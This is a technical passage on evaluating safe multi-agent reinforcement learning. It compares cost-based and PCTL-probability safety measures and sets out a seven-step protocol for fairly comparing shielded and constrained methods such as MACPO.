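In the ant tasks of Gu and colleagues, the cost is 1 for every step when the robot is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or has toppled over. The total cost is therefore the number of unsafe steps, while a PCTL formula such as P≤0.1(◇ unsafe) limits the share of runs with at least one such step.

With episodes of 1,000 steps, an average undiscounted cost of 1.4 could mean that anywhere from 0.14% to 100% of runs are unsafe. An average of 0.1 limits the share to 10%, because each unsafe run contributes at least 1, but this bound doesn't hold if costs are discounted.

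An undiscounted cost of 1 would make the two measures agree for an event that can happen only once, such as a capture. But MACPO's theory requires discounting, because ν grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note in their work on the 2025 budget shield that the best policy may also need memory when only the reward is discounted. A network that sees only the current state may then be unable to represent that policy. This conversion also does not work for nested formulas.

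### Designing a fair comparison

No single baseline can measure all four costs. For the Imperial method, a designer would need these comparisons:

| Source of the cost | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The safety limits | The best reward in the model with and without the limits |
| Excess strictness | The best reward within the limits and the best reward the method allows |
| Learning | The best reward the method allows and the trained team's reward, at several points in training |
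| Building and checking | Computing time and expert hours, with and without the method |

When the model is too large to solve, the best rewards in this table are unknown, and the designer has to compare trained teams instead. A fair experiment would then proceed as follows:

1. Give all methods the same information. If the shield uses the cameras' detection probabilities, an unconstrained team should be able to use them too, for example in planning its routes. If one team receives rewards for completed options, so should the others. A useful extra baseline is a team that follows an abstract policy chosen only for its reward. It has the same help as the shielded team but no safety limits.

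2. Match the training. Each method should get the same number of interactions and the same effort in tuning its settings. The number of runs should suit the difference of interest. With a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs, as in the Imperial experiment, detecting a difference of 0.05 in reward with 80% probability takes about 30 runs per method.

3. Count violations during training as well as after it. Two teams may both end with a capture rate of 0.1 although one was captured 500 times during training and the other 5,000 times. As Brorholt and colleagues note, avoiding violations during training competes with both final safety and reward, so final results alone favour methods that take their risks early. The counts should also cover separate stretches of training. On one ant task in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, the average cost exceeded the limit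 between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions and then fell back below it, which a single measurement at one million would have missed.

4. Measure safety in the same way for every method. If the requirement is a PCTL formula, the designer should estimate its probability for the MACPO team too, instead of comparing MACPO's average cost with the shielded team's capture rate.

5. Repeat the experiment with several risk limits. Suppose that, in the toy example, method A returns 7 with a risk of 0.10 and method B returns 8.5 with a risk of 0.15. Both are on the frontier, so B earns more only because it takes more risk. A method that returns 6.5 with a risk of 0.10 is 0.5 below the frontier. The graph should show the measured risk, because a cautious method may use only part of its limit. SC2's experiments compared rewards at two thresholds, but five or six would show more clearly where extra risk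 stops paying off.

6. Report how often the shield intervenes, both early and late in training. If it still blocks a fifth of the agents' actions at the end, the reward depends on the shield as much as on what the agents have learned. The designer should then test the team with the shield on and off. Penalties for blocked actions and rewards for completed options should not count towards the reported reward.

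7. Include the time for building and checking the model, along with the hours that experts spend on labels, maps and corrections. If this takes 20 hours of computing and the shield saves two hours of training per team, the computing time pays off after ten teams. If every new building needs a new model and only one team works there, it never does.
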